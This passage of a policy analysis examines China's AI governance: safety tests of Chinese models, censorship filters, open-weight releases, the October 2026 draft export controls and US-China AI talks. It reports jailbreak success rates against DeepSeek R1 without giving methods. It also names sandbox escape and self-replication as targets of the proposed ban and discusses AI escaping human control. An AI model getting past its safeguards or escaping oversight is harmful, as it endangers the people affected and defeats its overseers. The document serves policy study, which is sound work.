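The testers also have interests. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. CAICT works for a ministry that promotes the Chinese industry, and Fangcun is a safety company that benefits if more developers order tests. These interests don't make their results wrong, and neither CAISI nor CAICT published only what its government might have liked to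 hear. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking, and CAICT rated most of the Chinese models it tested as medium or high risk.

The choice of benchmarks can affect results as much as bias does. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public. AISI, which looked only at hacking, found a gap of five months on its shorter tasks. No comparable competing figures exist for V4 Pro's safeguards, because CAISI's main report on the model covered only ability and cost.

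Most of the results are also old by the standards of the field. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and three of their four Chinese models date from that year. The tests of Kimi K3 came about three months before the news that Moonshot had restricted cyberattacks. Z.ai has replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, whose weights it withheld for two weeks because of the same kind of danger. American developers have changed their models just as often, so an 8 percent rate from 2025 is weak evidence about their current models.

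### What each side chooses to measure

Concordia AI reports that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use overlapping methods, but CAICT found that Chinese benchmarks lean towards legal and value compliance and foreign ones towards frontier risks. CAICT's finding is credible because the institute designs such tests for the Chinese government and has no obvious reason to make them look narrow. Exceptions include CAICT's own test of coding models and the benchmarks for hacking and uncontrolled agents that Chinese university and state laboratories have built.

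American government tests also involve political judgments. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did. The Chinese safety test and this American one can grade the same answer in opposite ways. When R1 says that Taiwan has always been part of China, its answer meets the Chinese rules but counts as a fault in the American test. The two governments want roughly the same behavior from models on hacking and pathogens, so in principle they could use the same test for those risks.

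### Where the effort has gone

The tests quite strongly support the claim that Chinese developers have deliberately worked on political restrictions. The evidence includes server filters that intercept questions, stock answers in R1's weights, and refusals that become more common when only the country in a request changes. None of these studies found that American developers had a comparable set of restrictions on criticism of their own government.

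Chinese developers have done some work to keep their models from giving dangerous help, since GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests and several model families have improved. But when these tests took place, Chinese developers had done less of this work than Anthropic and OpenAI, especially on biology and long hacking tasks.

Neither the political controls nor the safety controls on R1 withstood deliberate attempts to get around them. Naseh and colleagues bypassed its political censorship in about 98 percent of cases, and CAISI got the updated version to comply with 94 percent of malicious requests. The two studies used different methods and different versions of R1, so their figures don't show which kind of control is stronger. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. This is roughly what one would expect from companies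 preparing for an official test that has no pass mark for resisting a determined user.

A model may also refuse political questions more often than dangerous requests even if its developer put equal effort into both. A question about Tiananmen Square is easy to recognise and can be given a stock reply. A request to fix a bug may look the same whether it comes from an engineer or a thief, and a developer whose model refuses both loses customers. Developers would probably have to spend much more on dangerous requests to reach the same refusal rate, so the rates alone can't show how a company divided its money or staff between the two.

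## Open-weight models and export controls

Many of the models in those tests are open-weight. Chinese regulators wrote most of their AI rules for online services, and those rules fit downloadable models poorly. The CAC can delay a chatbot's filing or order the operator to shut it down, but it has no such power over a copy of the weights on a server in Brazil. The company's own filters don't apply there either.

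In October 2026, two ministries proposed adding the weights of advanced models to China's export control list. The proposal is the closest China has come to regulating the publication of weights.

### What publishing weights requires

Uploading model weights is not clearly a public service under the Interim Measures, so the duty to register mostly falls on whoever runs the model. If Banyan, the invented Guangzhou company, publishes its weights and also offers a chatbot based on them, it has to file the chatbot. A Shenzhen start-up that offers the public its own service based on the weights also has to file or register. A bank in Nairobi that uses the weights for its Kenyan customers has no obligations to the CAC.

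The safety test indirectly affects the weights because it scores the model without its outer filters. This may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 kept its political restrictions when researchers downloaded it. But Banyan doesn't have to show that its safeguards would survive an attempt to remove them. TC260's framework and the AIIA commitments both touch on open models, but neither is binding.

Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that licensing a model's weights for use abroad counts as an export, and that registering is not the same as getting a licence.

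### Why the state supports openness

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as a way to make up for scarce computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A company short of chips can't run its model for users worldwide, but it can let others run the model on their own chips and improve it. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the model. They need this because, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

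Open weights also have a security benefit for the state. A bank or army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no provider can cut off its access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave the user dependent on its maker.

Open-weight models may also extend China's influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. That seems optimistic, because a government can use a Chinese model without adopting Chinese standards.

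Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A product director at Z.ai said the company has to do so to enter the American market, because Americans won't accept a Chinese company's online service. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, so the state evidently leaves companies a choice.

### Why officials had not stepped in

Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) considers what might lead officials to restrict future releases.

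Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to trigger a ban on open releases. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident who had it would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities. Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger, especially if people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster and China's reputation suffered. Proof that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership, though officials could respond by tightening controls on training data instead of banning open releases.

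Officials may also be counting on the fact that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months. Any new danger should therefore appear in American models first, which would give Beijing time to block the release of Chinese models that pose the same danger. This works only if the Americans report the danger and Chinese officials act before developers publish the weights.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's national security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States already has better ones. But smaller attackers can still do a lot of damage to other people. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

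### Tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars want "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理), under which the rules for an open model would depend on how sensitive it is. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out three tiers in May 2026, at a roundtable organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court:

- Basic and general-purpose technology would need only a filing.
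- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle keep core technology that affects national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion is so broad that it would surely cover GLM-5.3, which helped find more than 2,000 software flaws, and many ordinary coding models.

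In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some open-weight ones. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relayed the report, the participants also discussed making the leak or theft of core AI technology a national security offence. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public.

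### The draft of 16 October

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to an existing catalogue of export controls. CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 version that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list of others. Companies need a licence to export the restricted technologies.

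Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, with six proposed bans and 17 restrictions. These are the main ones, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

| Subject | Banned from export | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, above set thresholds and able to attack critical systems | AI that helps find software flaws, above set benchmarks |
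| Training data | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents with advanced planning, tool use or teamwork |
| Detecting fakes | Certain accurate systems for checking data that crosses the border | Other highly accurate detectors |
| Frontier models | – | Weights, source code and architecture |
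| Hardware | – | Certain chip designs and technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |
| Language | – | High-performance voice recognition and translation, including minority languages |

"Core data" is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or society. "Important data" is a less sensitive category.

The proposed hacking ban matters most for frontier risk. According to Colville, it covers abilities such as escaping sandboxes and self-replication, neither of which has a test in China's published standards. If the ministries adopt the ban, it will legally limit the export of systems with these abilities, but it would not stop companies from using them inside China.

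None of the AI entries in Akin's summary deals with models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. The draft's biomedical section bans the export of techniques for gain-of-function work, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but it has no entry for AI models that could explain those techniques.

Companies that publish restricted AI technology as open source would get an "automatic licence". The commerce ministry said in a published Q&A that such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reported them. Colville notes that no procedure yet exists for automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days.

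Suppose Banyan has a restricted model that it wants to offer abroad. Its duties would depend on how it does so:

| Banyan's plan | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Put a lightweight version on phones or laptops | Outside the controls |
| Run the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licence possible |
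| Give the weights to one customer in Jakarta | Export, licence required |
| Publish the weights for everyone | Export, automatic licence |

Strangely, the last two rows mean Banyan would face more scrutiny for giving the weights to one customer than for giving them to everyone, including that customer.

### Three ways to count as a frontier model

A model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten at the time of export.

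The threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's frontier AI law. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The second condition covers some models that fall below the first threshold. Many Chinese developers use mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a small share of the model's parameters is active for each token (piece of text). Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If Banyan's model has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion at a time, and trains on 40 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is about an eighth of the first threshold, although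 the model is well over the second. Banyan could stay under the second threshold as well by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is much vaguer. Possible measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety, and the draft does not specify who would rank the models. A model could therefore need a licence because it is widely used or ranks among the ten safest in the world.

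### Kimi K3 as an example

Moonshot's Kimi K3 would meet the size condition. ChinaTalk lists it among four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, though its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. It also ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard when it came out in July, so it might have met the ranking condition too if officials accepted that leaderboard.

The draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so Moonshot would not need a licence for the weights it published on 27 July. It would need one only for technology it has not published, such as training code. For a successor of the same size, Moonshot would need a licence, presumably an automatic one, before releasing the weights.

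But if the successor's hacking skills met the thresholds for the ban, Moonshot could not publish it at all. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 used a different measure from the draft, so they can't show how close K3 came to those thresholds.

### Registrations, comments and closed weights

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Companies already have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control requirement to Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review.

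Exporters state on the registration form who will receive the technology and in which country, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). This information is hard to give for a file that anyone can download. The form also covers exports made without a contract, a category that ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

The first test of the new controls came on 20 October, when DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer could have fallen under the controls because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Two days later, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.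 DeepSeek's registration may have been for DeepInfer.

Both companies therefore got through the process within a week. A small company might wait longer, because these two are well known and the government wanted to show that the system worked.

The comment period ended on 15 November. No final catalogue was known by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. For now, companies must register, but the new bans and licences are not in force.

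Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights.

The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but Alibaba had kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year, which Webster attributes mainly to its cloud business. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. If the ban takes effect, developers will have another reason to weaken a model's attack skills before publishing it, and a reason to prefer tests on which the model scores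 badly.

### Safety, technology or bargaining power

The commerce ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said the controls would prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The hacking ban and the licence for tools that find software flaws fit this explanation well. Even the exemption for online services makes some sense, because the company keeps control of the model.

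Most of the other AI entries are hard to explain as attempts to prevent misuse. Chip designs are not tools for attack, and a high safety ranking is an odd reason to restrict a model. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, even though a tool for breaking into hospital systems would still be dangerous after a better one appeared.

These clauses make more sense as protection for national technology. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say updating the catalogue is necessary to keep core technologies from leaving China. The controls on source code, chips and foreign takeovers fit that aim, but the automatic licence for open-source releases does not, since a government mainly worried about losing its best models would be unlikely to let companies release them freely.

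Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. United Daily News, a Taiwanese paper, presented it as retaliation for American restrictions on AI chips. The ministry denies that it targets any country, but there are precedents for using export controls this way. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In 2025 the commerce ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing export licences slowly. In November 2026 it extended a suspension of controls on gallium and other materials bound for the United States, but only until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

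The vague ranking condition and the ministry's power to add new cases for registration would both help a government that wanted leverage. The ministry has also promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. But once weights are public, China can't withhold them from one country while everyone else has them, so the leverage would come from the power to delay the next release.

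A few entries mainly concern the state's own security. According to ChinaTalk, these include the controls on training data and minority-language technology. Core data includes information that could threaten political security, so a model trained on it could face a ban even if it had no dangerous capabilities. None of the AI entries that Akin lists regulates a model's political output.

Protecting technology probably explains the largest number of AI entries, while safety best explains the hacking ban. The procedure for automatic licences could change that balance. It will give China its first real safety check on open weights if the ministry asks developers for evidence that strangers can't easily turn a model into a weapon. If the ministry asks only who is exporting what, officials will mostly learn which models are leaving the country.

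## Safety concern or political control

Observers disagree about the motives behind China's AI governance as a whole, as they do about the export draft. They have read the same documents but dispute whether China's leaders fear dangerous AI, fear losing political control, or mainly want growth and influence abroad.

### Four explanations

Concordia AI and the Carnegie researchers Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer think that concern about severe AI risks in China is real and growing. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently, according to Outlook India. Sheehan and Singer cite the increasingly detailed passages on weapons and loss of control in China's national risk framework. They agree with sceptics that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing still gives more weight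 to development than to risk. Both groups have some interest in concluding that the concern is real, since they bring Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss AI safety.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. Alex Colville, now at ASPI, replied in a 2025 article for the China Media Project that the official standards show what Chinese institutions mean by "safety", and that the Party's political security comes first in them. He accepts that some of the rules protect ordinary users, and supports talks between scientists on catastrophic risks. But every public chatbot has to satisfy the CAC, and Chinese companies and scientists have to work within the Party's goals. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* similarly describes information control as a core design requirement.

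Colville also raises a problem with how catastrophic AI risk is defined. Some Western lists of such risks include helping authoritarian governments manipulate what people read and believe. If that counts as a catastrophe, part of China's safety system makes it more likely.

A third explanation is that officials first built tools for political control and are now applying them to other dangers. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Party deals with a new technology in three steps: "control, harness, govern". With the internet, it cracked down on speech from about 2012 to 2014, then encouraged online business, and later passed laws on cybersecurity and privacy. With AI, the first step ran from 2021 to 2023, the "AI plus" campaign is the second, and the rules on companion chatbots begin the third.

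Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, also expects Chinese regulators to treat AI companies much as they treated the internet giants. Regulators mostly left those companies alone as long as they censored content, but cracked down on the whole sector once officials noticed the financial and social risks.

The last group thinks that Beijing puts development first and that its talk of safety mostly serves diplomacy. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire wants Washington to keep the talks narrow and put maximum pressure on China through export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes a milder view, comparing China's approach to the 2024 talks with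 past climate talks, which Beijing used partly to steady relations with Washington.

These explanations overlap. Sheehan has argued for both the first and the third. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. A leader who cared only about staying in power would therefore have good reason to prevent that. The explanations differ most over dangers that don't threaten the Party and over safety measures that would require China to give something up.

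### What leaders said before 2026

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. According to Concordia AI, it grouped this goal with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. Natural disasters threaten public safety, so the grouping suggests that the leadership meant more than forbidden content. But the call was one phrase in a decision that covered most of China's economic policy.

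At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He also said that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator, Concordia AI reported. The comparison supports two of the explanations, because Ding wanted safety measures but wanted them so that China could develop AI quickly. He was also speaking to foreign business leaders.

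In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. AI Safety in China reports that this was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. But the official summary did not mention generative AI or human-level AI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision and has rarely discussed large models in public. The session is therefore good evidence that the leadership was worried about AI in general, but much weaker evidence that it was worried about frontier models.

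Ten days earlier, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on national security in the Party's main theory journal. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He wanted technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which the newsletter took as a sign of concern about loss of control. That interpretation seems generous, because "controllable" is an old slogan, and Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS points out in DigiChina's forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

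### What Xi meant by loss of control

Xi Jinping used sharper language about AI on 8 July 2026, when he told Chinese scientists that it was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a change from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already is.

Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, includes the quotation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of encouraging Chinese statements. According to Arcesati, this was the first known time Xi spoke of losing control of AI in particular, though he had warned about losing control of future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January.

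The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagree about how much this means. Arcesati isn't sure that Chinese leaders worry about badly aligned models the way foreign safety researchers do. A day before the speech, the Party's theory journal published an essay that defined human control broadly enough to include people keeping their own judgement and power. Under that definition, a country would lose human control if its officials let AI make all their decisions, even if the AI always followed instructions.

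Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders have taken safety more seriously as Chinese models have approached the frontier. Leaders used to put safety near the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system. They also have more to gain from sharing foreigners' concerns, because foreigners are potential customers. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

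Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. By early December 2026, officials had produced a new risk framework and the export draft, but no new capability test was in force.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives conflicting impressions of the conference. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Graylin also found that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities.

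Both impressions may be accurate, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies. If so, the concern is real among researchers and has reached Xi's speeches, but it has had much less effect on the people who approve and build chatbots.

### Two warnings in September

At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC listed five AI risks: technical flaws, loss of control over models, agents, misuse and "technological hegemony" (Global Times, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*). Wang said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the danger shifts from harmful content to autonomous actions. These remarks suggest that the CAC's concerns extend beyond content.

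Wang's fifth risk lends more support to the sceptics. It covers foreign export controls and foreign tests of AI models. Wang called some of these tests misleading and said they were intended to discredit other countries' technology. If officials dismiss unwelcome test results as propaganda, they may miss real weaknesses in Chinese models.

Wang also mentioned biology, which led AI Safety in China to report that the regulator had flagged biological risks. In Global Times' account, however, Wang was talking about violations of research ethics and did not mention weapons. Sheehan tentatively suggests that Chinese officials seem less worried about biological terrorism than Americans because they don't see their country as a target for foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagrees, arguing that the Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst case. Gewirtz thinks officials doubted that AI added much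 to what terrorists could already do, and that they may be changing their minds.

Chen Yixin's September article, in a magazine published by the CAC, differed in emphasis from Wang's remarks. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, and called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He then discussed cyberattacks, foreign espionage, data leaks and war, and proposed a platform for monitoring AI risks. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* concluded that political security was central to Beijing's concerns.

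That conclusion probably relies too much on one minister. Chen runs a ministry that handles political security and catches spies, while Wang is deputy head of a cybersecurity bureau, so each stressed the dangers they deal with at work. Still, Chen's article shows how much a new "AI security" platform could cover. The same staff might watch for both hacking by AI agents and rumours about senior officials.

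### The talks with Washington

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but accepted no binding limits, so signing is weak evidence of Beijing's motives.

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. This fits the view that Beijing mainly wanted better relations. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing at first responded coldly to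 the idea of talks, then realised that they had little downside.

After the talks, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that a second round of talks never took place after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. This pause is poor evidence against Beijing because, according to Gewirtz, the new American administration didn't want safety talks at all.

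Trump's government became interested after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new AI dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would help keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that the agreement looked likely to end a two-year freeze. As the summit began, Sheehan thought the American side was pushing the subject and had low expectations of any real agreement.

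Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each government is supposed to use it to alert the other to serious incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

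At their latest summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its technology restrictions a few days earlier, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

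In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing may look more willing to cooperate than it is, because a government can propose strict rules at little risk when it expects the other side to refuse them. Beijing would show its motives more clearly if it reported a serious incident involving a Chinese model through the new channel. No such report is public, though the two governments might well keep one secret.

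### The new organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization is better evidence of what Beijing wants from diplomacy, because China designed it. The 29 founding members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xi then promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union.

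None of these promises is about testing dangerous models. Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw poorer countries towards Chinese technology. Graylin agrees about the intent but points out that the members do need training and computing power. In the more than 1,500 submissions the UN received for its own AI dialogue that month, governments generally gave priority to building their countries' AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's emphasis is therefore fairly normal for a government. The organisation is good evidence that Beijing wants influence, but it doesn't show that Beijing's safety concerns are insincere, since a government can want both.

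### What would count against each explanation

Almost any speech can fit all four explanations, so it helps to ask what each one rules out. These are reasonable tests, with the position in early December 2026:

| Explanation | What would count against it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Real concern about severe risk | Officials let companies release dangerous models and do nothing | Partly |
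| "Safety" mainly means the Party's security | A binding rule against a severe danger unrelated to political content | Only in weak or draft form |
| Content rules built tools for other risks | New controls come from other agencies, or content regulators drop severe risks from their tests | Partly |
| Development first, safety for diplomacy | Beijing accepts a real cost to its AI industry for the sake of safety | Partly, in draft form |

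The release of Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence against the view that Chinese officials are concerned about safety. They let Moonshot publish the weights even though the model was skilled at hacking, but they may not have known this in time. The proposed export ban on AI that can hack followed within three months, so officials did care about the risk but acted slowly.

That ban would also be the best evidence against the view that safety mainly means the Party's security. The ethics rules already require reviewers to consider whether people can control an AI system, though there is no standard yet for checking this. The rules on companion chatbots protect teenagers from emotional dependence, which has little to do with the Party's survival. These rules already show that *anquan* is not just a polite word for censorship. But Colville's claim is a weaker one about priorities, and the chatbot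 test and the filing process still support it.

The evidence that content rules built useful tools is mixed. In support of the idea, TC260 wrote the chatbot test and is now working on agent safety. But it dropped the sentence about malware and weapons when it turned its chatbot rules into a national standard, and the proposed hacking ban comes from the commerce and science ministries, not the CAC. Sheehan argues that Chinese companies already have so much compliance work that they do little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while American companies, with fewer rules to follow, have done more. The content rules may therefore have taken some staff and attention away from severe risks.

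The development-first view can explain most of the record, including the years without an AI law. It has more difficulty explaining the proposed hacking ban, because Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced their models' cyber functions and could lose customers as a result. But the ban would apply only to exports, and Beijing could soften it or trade it away in talks with Washington. If the talks collapse over chips and Beijing still adopts the ban and a demanding standard for agents, it will be hard to argue that its safety measures served only diplomacy.
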